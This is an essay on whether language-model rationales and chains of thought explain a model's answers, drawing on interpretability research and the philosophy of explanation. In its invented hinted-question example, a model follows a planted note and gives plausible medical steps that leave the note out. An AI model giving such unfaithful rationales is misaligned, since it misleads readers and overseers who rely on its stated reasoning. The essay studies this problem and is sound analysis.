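# Do a language model's rationales explain its outputs? Explanation with and without an explainer

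## Rationales, explanations and the question of who explains

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, which are computer programs that produce text by continuing text. When asked a question, a model often gives its answer along with a *rationale*, a text that states reasons or steps for the answer. A rationale is far easier to read than the billions of numbers inside the model, so researchers often take it as an explanation of why the model answered as it did.

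Whether they are entitled to do so depends partly on experiments and partly on a dispute in philosophy. Some philosophers hold that an explanation is a body of information, or a fact in the world, which can exist even if nobody explains anything. Others hold that explanation makes no sense apart from someone's act of explaining. On the first view, a rationale might explain a model's answer even though the model never meant to explain it.

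### How a model writes an answer and its reasons

A language model works on *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. It takes in all the text so far and computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. It picks one, usually by a weighted random draw, adds it to the text and repeats the computation on the longer text. A paragraph takes a hundred or more rounds. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) points out that reasoning models, which developers train to write at length before they answer, use the same loop. The loop has no special stage for reporting how an answer came about, so the model produces a reason in the same way as any other text.

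What varies is the text that the model has as input when it produces the reason. A *chain of thought* is a rationale that the model writes before the answer, so that it produces the answer with the steps already in its input. A *post-hoc rationale* comes after the answer already stands. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, gives formulas for both orders. In slightly simplified notation, with x for the question, r for the rationale and y for the answer, a chain of thought is

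r ∼ p(r | x), then y ∼ p(y | x, r)

and a post-hoc rationale is

y ∼ p(y | x), then r ∼ p(r | x, y).

The sign ∼ means "drawn from" and the bar means "given". In the post-hoc case r does not appear in the formula for y, so the rationale cannot have helped produce the answer, though it might still correctly describe what did. *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* (2024) bases much of its case on the point that asking for an explanation after the answer only starts another run of the model.

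A chain of thought may at least affect the model's answer. Researchers introduced it to get better answers, and its use as an explanation was a by-product. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compares it to a person thinking out loud, where the spoken steps feed back into the reasoning. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) similarly claims that prompting a model to think out loud puts more of the relevant computation into ordinary language. But it adds that when models have no special training in reasoning, their chains of thought are under the same pressure to look helpful and harmless as anything else they write.

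But a model does not necessarily use the steps in its input. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) reports that a simple linear probe can find the final answer in the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, before the chain of thought begins. Pushing the activations along the probe's direction can also change the answer. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, found much the same for a model's decision to call an external tool. By contrast, *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) describes an experiment that cut models off after each step and asked for the answer. Fewer than 4% of the answers that eventually came out correct were available after the first step. Both results can hold, since a probe may detect a leaning before the model can write out the answer. They do mean that a rationale can be post hoc even when it is written before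 the answer.

### The hinted question

An invented example, the *hinted question*, illustrates the problem. A multiple-choice question describes a patient with rheumatoid arthritis who has become tired and anaemic. Her red blood cells are small, and her ferritin, a protein that indicates how much iron the body has stored, is in the normal range. The options for the most likely cause are (A) folate deficiency, (B) iron deficiency, (C) anaemia of chronic inflammation and (D) vitamin B12 deficiency. Someone has added a note below the options: "The answer is C."

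The model writes three steps: long-lasting inflammation holds back the production of red cells; a normal ferritin counts against iron deficiency; and a shortage of folate or B12 makes red cells large, but this patient's are small. It then answers C and never mentions the note.

A doctor would find nothing odd in those steps, but a careful one might still choose B, because inflammation raises ferritin and a normal value can hide a shortage of iron. Without the note, the model might have answered B or it might still have answered C, and a reader can't tell which from the text. Researchers have tested real models with hints of this kind, and the section "Whether the stated steps caused the answer" describes the results.

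In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) urged researchers to distinguish plausibility from faithfulness, two standard terms they took from earlier work. *Plausibility* is how convincing an interpretation is to people. *Faithfulness* is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its output. The rationale in the hinted question is plausible, but it is unfaithful if the note alone produced the letter C.

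Jacovi and Goldberg argue that asking people to rate a rationale can measure only its plausibility, because people who understood the model well enough to judge faithfulness would not need the rationale. They give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an interpretation that the judge takes to be the model's actual reasoning. If the interpretation convinces the judge but misdescribes the model, it may be worse than none. Models are fairly good at producing such texts. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) calls their self-explanations plausible by default and attributes this to how developers train them.

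If a faithful explanation had to reproduce all of the model's arithmetic, no explanation would be faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg wanted faithfulness to be a matter of degree, since every interpretation simplifies and so loses something. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) say that a faithful explanation describes a correct *causal abstraction* of the computation, a simpler causal model whose variables and interventions correspond to those of the detailed system. It has to identify all the causally important factors and get their relations right. By that standard, a faithful rationale for the hinted question could omit nearly everything that happened inside the model, but it would have to mention the note if the note made the difference.

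As Sun observes, there is no observable record of a model's reasoning to compare a rationale with, so every test of faithfulness measures a proxy. A rationale may still be useful. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plausible to Actionable* that models' accounts of themselves can be highly plausible, questionably faithful and still a good basis for action. Even if the model got its C from the note, a doctor could check the three steps about inflammation and ferritin against a textbook and learn something about the patient, though she would not have learned why the model wrote C.

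### How often research depends on the difference

Some of the literature overlooks this. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a survey of methods for making AI systems understandable, lists chain-of-thought prompting among them and expects the results to be adequately faithful because they reflect the model's inherent reasoning. But someone would have to show that they reflect it, and the survey later mentions models that reach correct answers from incorrect steps.

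Barez and colleagues tried to count how many papers have something riding on the assumption. They drew on arXiv, the public server where much AI research first appears, and took papers at least eight pages long whose abstracts contained "CoT", "chain-of-thought" or "chain-based reasoning". The 1,000 most recent ran from 30 April 2024 to 5 June 2025. GPT-4o, a model made by OpenAI, then sorted the papers into five levels:

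- Level 0: the paper makes no claim that the chain of thought makes a model interpretable.
- Level 1: interpretability comes up only as framing. Strike out every such word and no method or conclusion changes.
- Level 2: the researchers show the chain of thought to people as an explanation, but no method or argument leans on it.
- Level 3: part of the method treats the chain of thought as an account of the model's internal computation, for instance when researchers diagnose a model's errors by reading it.
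- Level 4: the researchers rely on the chain of thought for safety, for instance to detect deception or to argue that a system is fit for use.

To separate the upper two levels from the rest, GPT-4o was instructed to ask which claims in a paper would turn out false if someone proved that chains of thought do not reflect the model's computation. For 217 papers, or 21.7%, the answer was a method or a safety argument (18.6% at level 3 and 3.1% at level 4). Another 15.2% were at level 2. The upper two levels included 14 of the 35 medical papers, 14 of the 37 papers on autonomous robots, and 3 of the 13 papers on law and finance, a group too small to say much about. By contrast, in a separate set of 276 papers whose central goal was interpretability, 165 did not involve chain of thought and 20 used it as the interpretability mechanism.

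The 21.7% figure is less reliable than its decimal point suggests. GPT-4o classified papers from excerpts of up to 12,000 characters, not from the full text. Barez and colleagues classified 100 random papers by hand, without looking at the model's labels, and their labels were within one level of GPT-4o's 80.0% of the time. This measure is lenient, because a single level separates a paper that only displays a chain of thought from one that depends on it. They reported a false positive rate of 14.3%, where a false positive is a paper that a person placed at level 0 or 1 and GPT-4o placed at level 3 or 4.

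In that check, GPT-4o gave ten papers a level 3 or 4 rating that the human reader did not. If it used those levels about as often in the sample as overall, roughly 22 times in 100, the reader rejected nearly half of those ratings. Most of the disputed papers used chains of thought inside a training method, for example to reward the model, without calling them explanations. The boundary is unclear, and one could defend GPT-4o's ratings because its instructions list rewarding individual reasoning steps as an example of level 3.

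An earlier count shows how much the boundary matters. In the first version of *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025) used the same sampling rule, period and model (GPT-4o), but with three classes and a different prompt. They got 24.4% overall and 16 of 42 medical papers, not far from the later numbers. For autonomous vehicles they got 17 of 27 (63%), while the later count gives 38% for autonomous robots. I would not rely on the figures for single fields. But even half of the 217 papers would be more than a hundred, in little over a year, whose results depend on the rationale being right about the model.

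### What "explanation" can mean

Philosophers call the thing to be explained the *explanandum* and what someone offers to explain it the *explanans*. Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim, who popularized the terms, applied both to sentences in 1948, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation*. Here the explanandum is the fact or event itself, which is more convenient. In the hinted question, the explanandum is the fact that the model wrote C, and the candidate explanans is the content of the three steps.

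The word "explain" can cause confusion because it has several uses. People explain what a word means, how to bake a pie, or why they made a decision, and in the last case they may only be justifying it, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. The three steps justify answering C, which is different from giving an account of why the model did answer C. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* defends the view that models can explain themselves by counting justifications as explanations, which are correct if they fit the structure of the subject. On that view, the rationale could be a fully correct explanation even if the note alone led the model to answer C. Barez and colleagues use "explanation" to mean an account of why and how the model produced its output, so on their view the rationale would fail in that case.

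The noun "explanation" is also ambiguous between an *act* and a *product*, as "translation" and "performance" are. The act is what a speaker does to make an audience understand something, as in "Her explanation took an hour." The product is what such an act would put forward, considered apart from anyone's putting it forward. "Her explanation is true" is about the product, since an hour of talking can't be true.

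Theories of explanation tend to start from one sense or the other. For Hempel, an explanation is an argument with a certain logical form and doesn't involve a speaker. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Explanation* contrasts this with Peter Achinstein's account, in which a person explains something only by speaking with the intention of making it understood. If rationales had to meet Achinstein's condition, researchers would first have to find out whether a language model has intentions towards its readers. That question is far from being answered, so it would be very convenient to avoid it.

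### The argument for leaving intent aside

One can put the case for skipping it in four steps.

1. An explanation is a product, a body of information or a fact about why something happened, and it needs no act of explaining.
2. A rationale expresses such a product, because its sentences state why the model gave its output.
3. If what the rationale expresses is right about the model, it explains the output.
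4. So researchers can treat the rationale as an explanation of the output without settling what the model intended, or whether it intended anything.

Step 3 is conditional, so someone could accept all four steps and still believe that most rationales explain nothing, because most of them are wrong about the model. The argument only removes one reason for refusing to count the three steps in the hinted question as an explanation, namely that the model may not have meant them as one. It doesn't justify believing those three steps.

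The next section, "Explanation as information or fact, with no act of explaining", presents the case for step 1, and "Explanation as something a speaker does" presents the case against it. "What a rationale says, and which fact it explains" covers step 2, where it matters that the rationale's three steps are all about anaemia and not about a language model. For step 3, "Whether the stated steps caused the answer" covers the condition that the rationale be right about the model, and "Whether a rationale helps an observer predict the model" covers whether a reader learns anything from the rationale. "What the model's intent and self-knowledge still matter for" covers step 4, and "What follows for treating rationales as explanations" covers how much of the argument is left.

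## Explanation as information or fact, with no act of explaining

Logicians have long counted certain sequences of formulas as proofs, whether or not anyone has ever used them to convince anybody. Several philosophers have wanted a similar notion of explanation, one that requires no explainer, but they disagree about what an explanation would then consist of.

### Hempel and the comparison with proof

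Hempel, in *Aspects of Scientific Explanation* (1965), granted that people ordinarily explain things to other people. To explain something to a person is to make them understand it, so the same account may explain a fact to one person and leave another baffled. He called this the pragmatic sense of the word. Pragmatics is the part of the study of language that considers who is using it.

"Proof" has a pragmatic sense too. An argument that satisfies a beginner may not be a proof to a mathematician, and the psychologist Jean Piaget studied which standards of proof children have at different ages. But mathematicians also need a sense in which an argument proves a theorem regardless of who reads it. Proof theory, the branch of logic that treats proofs as formal objects, provides one. Hempel thought science needed a concept of explanation of this kind, because the evidence for a scientific law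 doesn't depend on who tests it.

His candidate was the *deductive-nomological* model ("nomological" means roughly "lawful"). According to the model, an explanation is a deductive argument whose conclusion describes the explanandum. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists the conditions: the premises must be true, the conclusion must follow from them, and at least one premise must be a law of nature that the argument can't do without. In outline:

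L₁, …, Lᵣ (laws)

C₁, …, Cₖ (particular circumstances)

therefore E (the explanandum)

All gases expand when heated at constant pressure. Someone heated a gas at constant pressure, so it expanded. This argument shows that the expansion was to be expected, given the law and the circumstances. By contrast, all the members of a certain school board may be bald, but that is an accident and doesn't explain why any one of them has no hair. An explanation from a law and circumstances doesn't refer to a speaker or a listener.

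Real explanations rarely take this form. "The butter melted because I put it in a hot frying pan" contains no law. This didn't bother Hempel, because mathematicians skip steps as well. Proof theory gives a standard for judging their proofs rather than a description of how they write them. By that standard some gaps are harmless, while others invalidate the proof, as in the attempts to derive Euclid's parallel postulate from his other postulates. One critic objected that a person can explain to a Yugoslav mechanic what is wrong with a car by gestures alone, without giving an argument. Hempel answered that this was like rejecting a definition of mathematical proof because it doesn't fit the word "proof" in "86 proof Scotch".

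He didn't deny that listeners matter. He mentioned a man whose house got cold whenever he watched television in winter, because the set warmed the thermostat directly above it, which shut off the heating. The man only needed to be told where the television was. How much he needed to hear depended on what he already knew about thermostats, but the television made the house cold regardless of what he knew.

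### The flagpole and its shadow

Explanations differ from proofs in how they can be checked, and the difference matters a great deal for rationales. A logician can check a formal proof from its form alone, without knowing what the symbols refer to. If Hempel's model were complete, checking an explanation would be only slightly harder. One would check whether the argument is valid, whether it needs its law, and whether its premises are true.

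Wesley Salmon, in *The Second Decade (1958-67)*, part of his history of the subject, collects the cases that persuaded many philosophers otherwise. The best known is Sylvain Bromberger's flagpole. A pole of height h stands on level ground, with the sun at an angle θ above the horizon. Since light travels in straight lines, the length s of the shadow is

s = h / tan θ.

If the pole is 10 metres tall and the sun is at 30 degrees, the shadow is about 17.3 metres long. This derivation meets all of Hempel's conditions, and it seems to explain the length of the shadow. But one can turn the formula round:

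h = s tan θ.

The length of the shadow and the angle of the sun also yield the height of the pole. This argument is valid and has true premises, including the same law, but hardly anyone would say that the pole is 10 metres tall because its shadow is 17.3 metres long.

Salmon's diagnosis is that the pole causes the shadow, not the reverse. Hempel could not just add this to his model. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he was unwilling to treat causation as a basic notion and hoped to account for it in terms of laws, understood as regularities. But the regularity between poles and shadows holds in both directions.

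When a barometer falls sharply, a storm follows. Salmon points out that even if this were a strict law, the reading would not explain the storm, because the state of the atmosphere causes both. A chain of thought and the answer after it could be related in the same way. If the model had already settled on its answer before it wrote the first step, as the probing experiments suggest can happen, the steps might be a good sign of that answer without being the reason for it.

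In the other case, from Michael Scriven, someone drops an atom bomb on a bridge, but saboteurs blow the bridge up with dynamite while the bomb is still falling. Bombs like this always destroy bridges like this, so one can apparently derive the bridge's destruction from the dropping of the bomb. Hempel replied that the derivation falsely assumes that the bridge was still there when the blast arrived. This reply answers the bridge case, but Lewis, in *Causal Explanation* (1986), lists the general problem among the model's failures. Conditions that suffice for an event by law may include something that would have caused it if something else hadn't caused it first.

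The hinted question could easily be a case of this. Suppose that C is the right answer, that the model reliably gets such questions right, and that its three steps show why C is right. We can then derive that the model will write C. If the note produced the letter before any of the medical reasoning had an effect, the derivation is still valid, but the cause it identifies is wrong.

One can give up the idea that a sound argument is always an explanation and still keep Hempel's claim that explanation needn't mention persons. Adding a speaker or an audience to the bad derivation of the pole's height would not repair it. If Salmon is right, the derivation lacks a fact about causes, and the pole would cast its shadow whether or not anyone was there. But checking that an argument is sound is then not enough to show that it explains. Nobody can tell from the text of a rationale alone, however logical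 it is, whether it gives the causes.

### Lewis on causal histories

David Lewis held that explanations of events are entirely about their causes. He starts with a car crash caused by ice on the road, a bald tyre, a drunk driver, a blind corner and an approaching car. Without any one of these, the crash would not have happened or would have been much less probable. Each of them had its own causes, such as the availability of petrol and the birth of the driver's paternal grandmother, and these were also causes of the crash.

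The *causal history* of an event consists of the event itself, everything it depends on, either directly or through a chain of other events, and the relations of dependence among them. When one person says that the tyre caused the crash and another says that the drink did, they may agree about the causal history and only be interested in different parts of it.

Lewis holds that to explain an event is to give information about its causal history. He takes from Bromberger the distinction between the act of explaining and its product. In the act, someone who has such information tries to pass it on. The product is a proposition about the causal history, which Lewis calls a chunk of explanatory information. People may have conveyed it often, once or never, and it might even be too long to express in any language people could use.

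The strongest true proposition about an event's causal history contains the whole truth about that history. Lewis calls it the whole explanation and thinks it very unlikely that anyone could ever know so much. In this sense, the letter C would have an explanation even if the model had written nothing else.

Lewis also says that things other than people can explain. A theory may provide explanatory information by implying it, "whether or not anyone draws the inference", and even if nobody has ever thought of the theory. This strongly supports step 1 of the argument, but it doesn't establish step 2. A theory in Lewis's sense is a collection of premises, so its content is already settled, whereas a rationale is a string of words, and someone still has to establish what claim about the model those words express.

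### How little it takes to give some information

On this account, a person can explain an event without naming a cause. They can say that its causal history contains an event of a certain kind without knowing which event it was, or that the process was a case of negative feedback without knowing what did the damping. The information can also be negative. In Lewis's example, someone asks why a CIA man was there when His Excellency dropped dead, and is told that it was just coincidence. That answer rules out a plot without naming a cause.

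He even defends the doctor in the old joke who explains that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue". The doctor has said very little, but he has ruled out some possibilities. One is that opium does nothing, and merchants who want to sell it as a sleeping drug secretly give every patient a real one.

Bradford Skow's encyclopedia article *Causal explanation* gives the test behind these examples. A *complete hypothesis* about an event's causes lists some causes and states that there were no others. A statement gives information about the causes if and only if it is incompatible with at least one complete hypothesis.

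As Skow points out, that may be too generous. If someone breaks a window with a baseball bat, "The window broke because there are no ghosts" passes the test, since it rules out every hypothesis on which a ghost helped. A defender of Lewis can say the sentence is true but pointless, because everybody already knows there are no ghosts, but this defence doesn't work for all cases. Suppose that radioactive decay has no causes. Then "This radium atom decayed because its decay was uncaused" would be an explanation by Lewis's test and might be news to the listener, but it still doesn't look like a true answer to why the atom decayed.

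James Woodward's theory, which Skow also discusses, is stricter. It requires an explanation to give information about how the event would have been different if certain conditions had been different. This correctly rules out the remark about ghosts, but it causes trouble when an event has a backup cause. If the window-breaker had friends nearby who would have smashed the window in the same way and at the same moment had he failed to, then "It broke because he hit it with a bat" gives no information about how to save the window. Most people would still call it a true explanation. Researchers who test a rationale by removing a hint and checking whether the answer changes can run into the same problem, because a model might have a second route to the same answer.

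A low threshold makes being an explanation less of an achievement. "The model wrote C because it computes which token is likely to come next" easily passes Lewis's test. Lewis accepted this. He thought we should ask how much a small or faulty piece of information contains and what is wrong with it, rather than argue about whether it deserves the name "explanation".

### Ways of explaining badly

Lewis then lists what can be wrong with an act of explaining, and much of the list fits rationales well. The information may be false, or true but so weak that it excludes hardly anything. It may concern a part of the causal history that the listener doesn't care about. The explainer may have failed to correct a false belief the listener already had about the causes. Or the information may be correct, "but not thanks to the explainer", who said something he didn't know and had no good reason to believe.

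This last defect shows how sharply Lewis separates the act of explaining from the information given. Somebody who names the cause of the crash by a lucky guess has explained it badly, but his information is correct. Likewise, a rationale that got the causes of an answer right by luck would be as informative about them as one written by somebody who knew them, but the reader would have no reason to believe it. A listener normally trusts an explanation partly because he thinks the explainer knows. A researcher who sets the explainer aside needs another reason to trust the rationale, perhaps from experiments on the model.

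Lewis also insists that an explanation is no better for being what people hope to hear. Some philosophers had required a good explanation to show that the event was probable, or that familiar processes produced it. He compares them to someone who thinks that a good explanation of current events must reveal the CIA's secret doings, when one should simply say whether the CIA played a part. By the same reasoning, familiar medical steps make a rationale a better explanation of the model's answer only if something like those steps produced the answer.

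According to Lewis, none of this is unique to explanation. The same faults can occur when people give information about any large and complicated structure, and his example is Melbourne's rail and tram network. He concludes that there is no separate subject called the pragmatics of explanation. Achinstein, who thinks that explaining requires an intention to make something understood, disagrees. The section "Explanation as something a speaker does" presents his view. How much a given reader learns from the same information is also a real question, which the section "Whether a rationale helps an observer predict the model" discusses.

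Lewis and Hempel differ most clearly over incomplete explanations. Hempel compared a vague causal statement to a note saying that treasure is hidden somewhere, which may help but is not itself treasure. Lewis replied that the treasure is more like one scattered by a shipwreck. Nobody will ever find all of it, but every coin is worth having and is also a clue to where to find more.

### Railton's ideal text

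Peter Railton reached a similar position while keeping more of Hempel's view. In *Probability, Explanation, and Information* (1981), he considers answers such as "The Geiger counter is clicking because the rock contains uranium." This answer includes no law and no derivation, but it would be absurdly strict to say that it explains nothing.

Railton proposes to compare such answers with an *ideal explanatory text*. For an event with ordinary causes, this text would contain a law-based account of every link in the causal network that led to it, describe the mechanisms, and derive the laws from deeper theory. For the clicking counter, it would cover the uranium, how its nuclei decay, and how the counter works. Nobody could write such a text down, and it is infinite if time has no beginning or is infinitely divisible. According to Railton, scientists want to be able to fill in any part of it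 that someone asks about.

A statement carries explanatory information to the extent that it reduces uncertainty about this text. Suppose someone understands all the words in the text but doesn't know what the text contains. If the remark about uranium lets him correctly answer some questions about the contents, it carries information. Statements therefore fall on a scale, from those that reveal nothing about the text up to the full text itself. "The muon decayed because it was unstable" is near the bottom but above zero, because it rules out the possibility that something struck the particle. The accounts in physics textbooks are much higher on the scale.

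A fragment of the ideal text can therefore explain even if no one has written the whole text. Railton says that a proposed explanation supplies explanatory information if it correctly answers questions about the ideal text, whether or not people know that it does. Like Hempel, he treats whether people regard it as informative as a matter of pragmatics.

The notion of information is the weak point. Engineers measure information by the statistical rarity of signals, but Railton needs a different notion, because his information is *about* something. A television test pattern may take a lot of capacity to transmit yet give the viewer almost no information about anything. Railton admits that he has no adequate theory of this kind of information. He also admits that "The ideal text contains more than a hundred English words" counts as slightly explanatory by his definition, though he places it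 at the very bottom of the scale. The scale can therefore rank clear cases, but it can't measure how much explanatory information a particular rationale contains.

Lewis thought that little disagreement remained between him and Railton. Railton's structure consists of arguments and Lewis's of events, but both treat explaining as giving some of the information about a structure too large to convey in full. They still disagreed about whether the laws themselves are part of explanatory information, and Lewis doubted that anyone could settle the question.

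### Events that happen by chance

Railton's main subject was chance, which matters here because a language model usually picks each token by a weighted random draw. Railton says that the ideal text for a chance event derives the event's probability and then adds that the event occurred. The probability need not be high. In his example, a herbicide lowers a milkweed's chance of surviving the next 24 hours from 0.9999 to 0.05, and one sprayed plant survives. The explanation is that the plant's state gave it a 5% chance of surviving, and that by chance it survived. The spraying belongs in this explanation even though it made survival less likely.

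Suppose, to invent a figure, that the model in the hinted question gave C a probability of 0.7 and B a probability of 0.3, and the draw came out as C. If the draw were truly a matter of chance, the ideal text would say how the numbers in the model and the text in its input produced the 0.7, and would then report the result of the draw. It would contain no reason why the model wrote C and not B on that occasion, because there would be none. (Computers generally make such draws with a deterministic procedure that imitates chance, so strictly the text would have to include the state of that procedure.)

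A rationale seldom shows that an output was a close call. The three steps make C look like the only reasonable conclusion, and they would do so even if the model had been close to writing B. According to Lewis, a good explanation should present an event as probable only if it was probable. A rationale that made a close call look certain would therefore be partly misleading, even if it gave the considerations that raised the probability of C.

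### Explanations as things in the world

For Lewis, an explanation that nobody gives is still a proposition, something that a person could believe or a sentence could express. Other philosophers say that an explanation is the causes themselves. In *Scientific Explanation* (1989), Paul Humphreys describes how physicians in Los Angeles and New York began to see a cluster of formerly rare illnesses in 1981, mostly in young men, and searched systematically for the explanation. Humphreys says that they were looking for "a real thing, a cause of the sickness", not an argument, a speech act or a set of sentences. Nobody could answer why the patients were ill until researchers found that cause in the retroviruses that cause AIDS.

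Humphreys has a standard form for reporting such discoveries: Y occurred because of Φ, despite Ψ. Φ lists causes that contributed to the event, and Ψ lists causes that worked against it. For example, Albert dies because of his infection with plague, despite the antibiotic his doctors gave him. Humphreys says that the explanation consists in the causes Φ refers to, and that the sentence only conveys it. The sentence can be true without being complete. The physicians had not found everything that raised or lowered a patient's risk, and later discoveries could add to their account without showing it was wrong.

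On the *ontic view*, an explanation is the set of facts responsible for the thing being explained. *Ontic or epistemic conception of explanation* traces this view to J. Coffa and credits Salmon with developing it. In Salmon's version, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, the relevant facts are continuous physical processes and the interactions in which they change one another. For example, two billiard balls roll and collide, each carrying any scratch it has picked up along its path. An explanation has to trace those paths and the collision. Salmon wrote that explanations of this kind "exist whether or not anyone ever discovers or describes them".

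Carl Craver supports the view by distinguishing the ways people use the verb "explain". In *The Ontic Account of Scientific Explanation* (2014), he compares four sentences about explaining the action potential, the electrical pulse that travels along a nerve cell.

- Jon explains the action potential. (Jon is a teacher, and this is a communicative act.)
- The flow of sodium and potassium ions across the cell membrane explains the action potential. (This is the ontic sense.)
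- The Hodgkin-Huxley model, a famous set of equations, explains the action potential. (This is the sense that applies to texts.)
- Jon's mental representation of the mechanism explains the action potential. (This is the cognitive sense, for which people would more naturally talk of understanding.)

To show that these senses of "explain" differ, Craver joins their subjects in one sentence. "Jon and the flow of ions explain the action potential" sounds wrong because Jon explains it by lecturing about it, while the ions explain it by producing it. The statement about the ions involves no audience or text, and it could be true even if nobody had ever known it.

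This is good evidence that English speakers use the word in several ways, but it doesn't establish that the ontic use is the basic one. Some critics think it is shorthand to say that facts explain things. On their view, the flow of ions "explains" the pulse only in the sense that someone could explain the pulse by citing it. Craver himself notes that the German verb *erklären* lacks the ambiguity because it carries the idea of making something clear, and a theory of explanation should not depend on a peculiarity of English.

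He has a better argument, which doesn't depend on the verb. Suppose Jon tells his class that black holes inside the cell produce action potentials, and the students understand him perfectly and repeat it in the exam. Jon has communicated successfully, but his explanation is false because nerve cells don't work that way. So anyone who wants to tell good explanations from bad ones has to look beyond the lecture and the listeners to the facts. This argument is convincing, but it shows only that correct explanations depend on such facts. Someone could accept it and still say that the explanation is what Jon asserts, and that the facts make it true or false.

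### Whether a fact can be a bad explanation

One objection to the ontic view remains. People call explanations inaccurate, simplified, elegant, or better than their rivals, but a flow of ions can't be any of these things. It doesn't describe anything, so it can't be inaccurate or leave anything out. If explanations are facts, it seems there are no bad explanations.

Bokulich (2016), in *Toward an Eikonic Conception of Explanation*, argues for abandoning the ontic view. On her alternative, named after the Greek word for an image, an explanation is in the first instance an explanation of a phenomenon as scientists represent it within a particular research programme. She claims, among other advantages, that this view lets people talk about how good an explanation is and makes better sense of the models and fictions that scientists use. For example, physicists explain the behaviour of gases by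 treating them as collections of perfectly elastic spheres. No gas is like that, so there is no such fact that could be the explanation.

Craver replies that these judgements are about texts and acts of communication, and that facts settle them. Scientists distinguish a model that shows how something could happen from one that shows how it does happen, and a model that merely predicts from one that explains. They can't draw these distinctions by examining the models alone. An idealised model, despite its distortions, conveys explanatory information because it represents certain real structures. Questions about diagrams, lectures and usable models are legitimate, but Craver considers them "downstream" from the question of what explains what.

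The reply handles inaccuracy well. Jon's lecture can be wrong even though the ions cannot, and we lose little by calling the lecture a false description of the explanation. The distinction between plausible and faithful rationales works the same way. A plausible rationale shows how a sensible reasoner could have reached the answer, while a faithful one shows how the model reached it.

Idealisation is harder for the ontic theorist, who must say how far a text can depart from the facts and still describe them. Lewis has the same problem, since he allows that a false proposition can be more or less close to the truth. He reports that some plausible attempts to define this closeness failed disastrously and that others conflicted with one another. Railton doubted that a sharp line separates a simplified picture of a real process from a mere aid to the imagination. Scientists manage without a definition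 in practice, but two researchers might honestly disagree about whether a loose rationale is a rough description of a model's computation or just a story.

Another difficulty is determining which facts belong to an explanation. If the explanation of the crash is everything responsible for it, then it includes the driver's grandmother, and nobody has ever found or given such an explanation. If it is a smaller set of facts, something has to select them, and Lewis's remarks about the tyre and the drink suggest that people's interests do. An ontic theorist can accept this. Once someone has asked a definite question, which facts bear on it need not depend on anyone's opinion, although the account then needs people to ask the questions.

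### The hinted question on each view

In the hinted question, the causal history of the letter C includes the question, the note, the model's computation, the training that gave the model its numbers, and the people who wrote the training text. For Lewis, the three steps explain why the model wrote C to the extent that they give true information about this history. The section "What a rationale says, and which fact it explains" discusses whether sentences about ferritin give any information about a language model. This section assumes that a reader takes the rationale to mean that the facts about inflammation and ferritin led the model to C.

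If the note alone produced the letter, the rationale's claim is false and misinforms the reader. Lewis would not mind whether one called it a bad explanation or no explanation. If the note and the ferritin both contributed, what the rationale states is true but incomplete, and it explains something. It still serves the reader badly, because it omits the note, which is probably the part of the history she would most want to know about. If she assumed that nobody had given the model a hint, she will go on assuming it.

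This makes Lewis's standard much lower than that of Barez and colleagues, who require a faithful explanation to identify all the causally important factors. Craver similarly wants explanatory models to include all the relevant information and nothing else. If the note and the ferritin both mattered, the same rationale can meet Lewis's standard and fail the stricter one. Step 3 of the argument says that a rationale explains the output if it is right about the model. This condition is easier to meet if "right" means only that the rationale contains no falsehood than if it also means that the rationale omits nothing important.

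On the ontic view, the explanation is whatever in the model's computation, input and past was responsible for the letter C. It existed before anyone asked for reasons, and the text can at most describe it. Step 3 therefore has to become "a correct rationale conveys information about the explanation." A defender of the argument can accept this change, because Craver allows that texts explain in a separate sense of the word. Finding the responsible facts in a neural network is a separate problem, discussed in "Whether the stated steps caused the answer."

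The rewording does bring out that a chain of thought may be among the causes of the answer it is meant to explain. Craver points out that equations don't produce nerve impulses, so there is no danger of confusing the Hodgkin-Huxley model with the mechanism it describes. The words of a chain of thought, however, are in the language model's input when it writes its answer. Suppose the note led the model to write three steps in favour of C, and those steps then made C almost certain. The steps would be part of the explanation in the ontic sense, because they helped to produce the answer, but they would describe its causes poorly, because they leave out the note. A researcher who shows that altering the steps alters the answer has shown that the steps are causes, but not that they describe the causes correctly.

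## Explanation as something a speaker does

Hempel, Lewis and Craver all think that a person who explains something passes on an explanation that already existed. Achinstein, in *The Nature of Explanation* (1983), first works out what people do when they explain something, and only then says what an explanation is. He thinks nobody can understand what an explanation is without referring to the act of explaining, which looks like a flat denial of step 1.

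### What a person does in explaining

Promising, ordering and warning are *speech acts*, things a person does by saying something. Philosophers also call them *illocutions*, so people call Achinstein's theory illocutionary. Saying the right words isn't enough to perform a speech act. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts*, someone who says "I hereby promise to climb the Eiffel Tower" in their sleep hasn't promised anything.

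Suppose a speaker explains why the tides occur. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Achinstein's central condition is that she speaks with a particular intention, which has an end and a means.

- The end is to make it understandable why the tides occur.
- The means is to give her audience the knowledge that her words express a correct answer to the question "Why do the tides occur?"

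The first part rules out the sleeper, who intends nothing, and the second rules out hints. In *How General Do Theories of Explanation Have to Be?*, Nickel (2010) imagines someone asking why the tides are always high on opposite sides of the Earth and getting the reply "Newton is really important here." The speaker may hope to bring gravity to mind, and may well succeed, but he hasn't explained the tides because, in Achinstein's terms, he doesn't intend anyone to learn that those words answer the question.

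The condition concerns what the speaker intends, so a teacher could meet it even if the class understood nothing. Gaszczyk adds, in *Helping others to understand*, that Achinstein requires the speaker to understand the matter herself.

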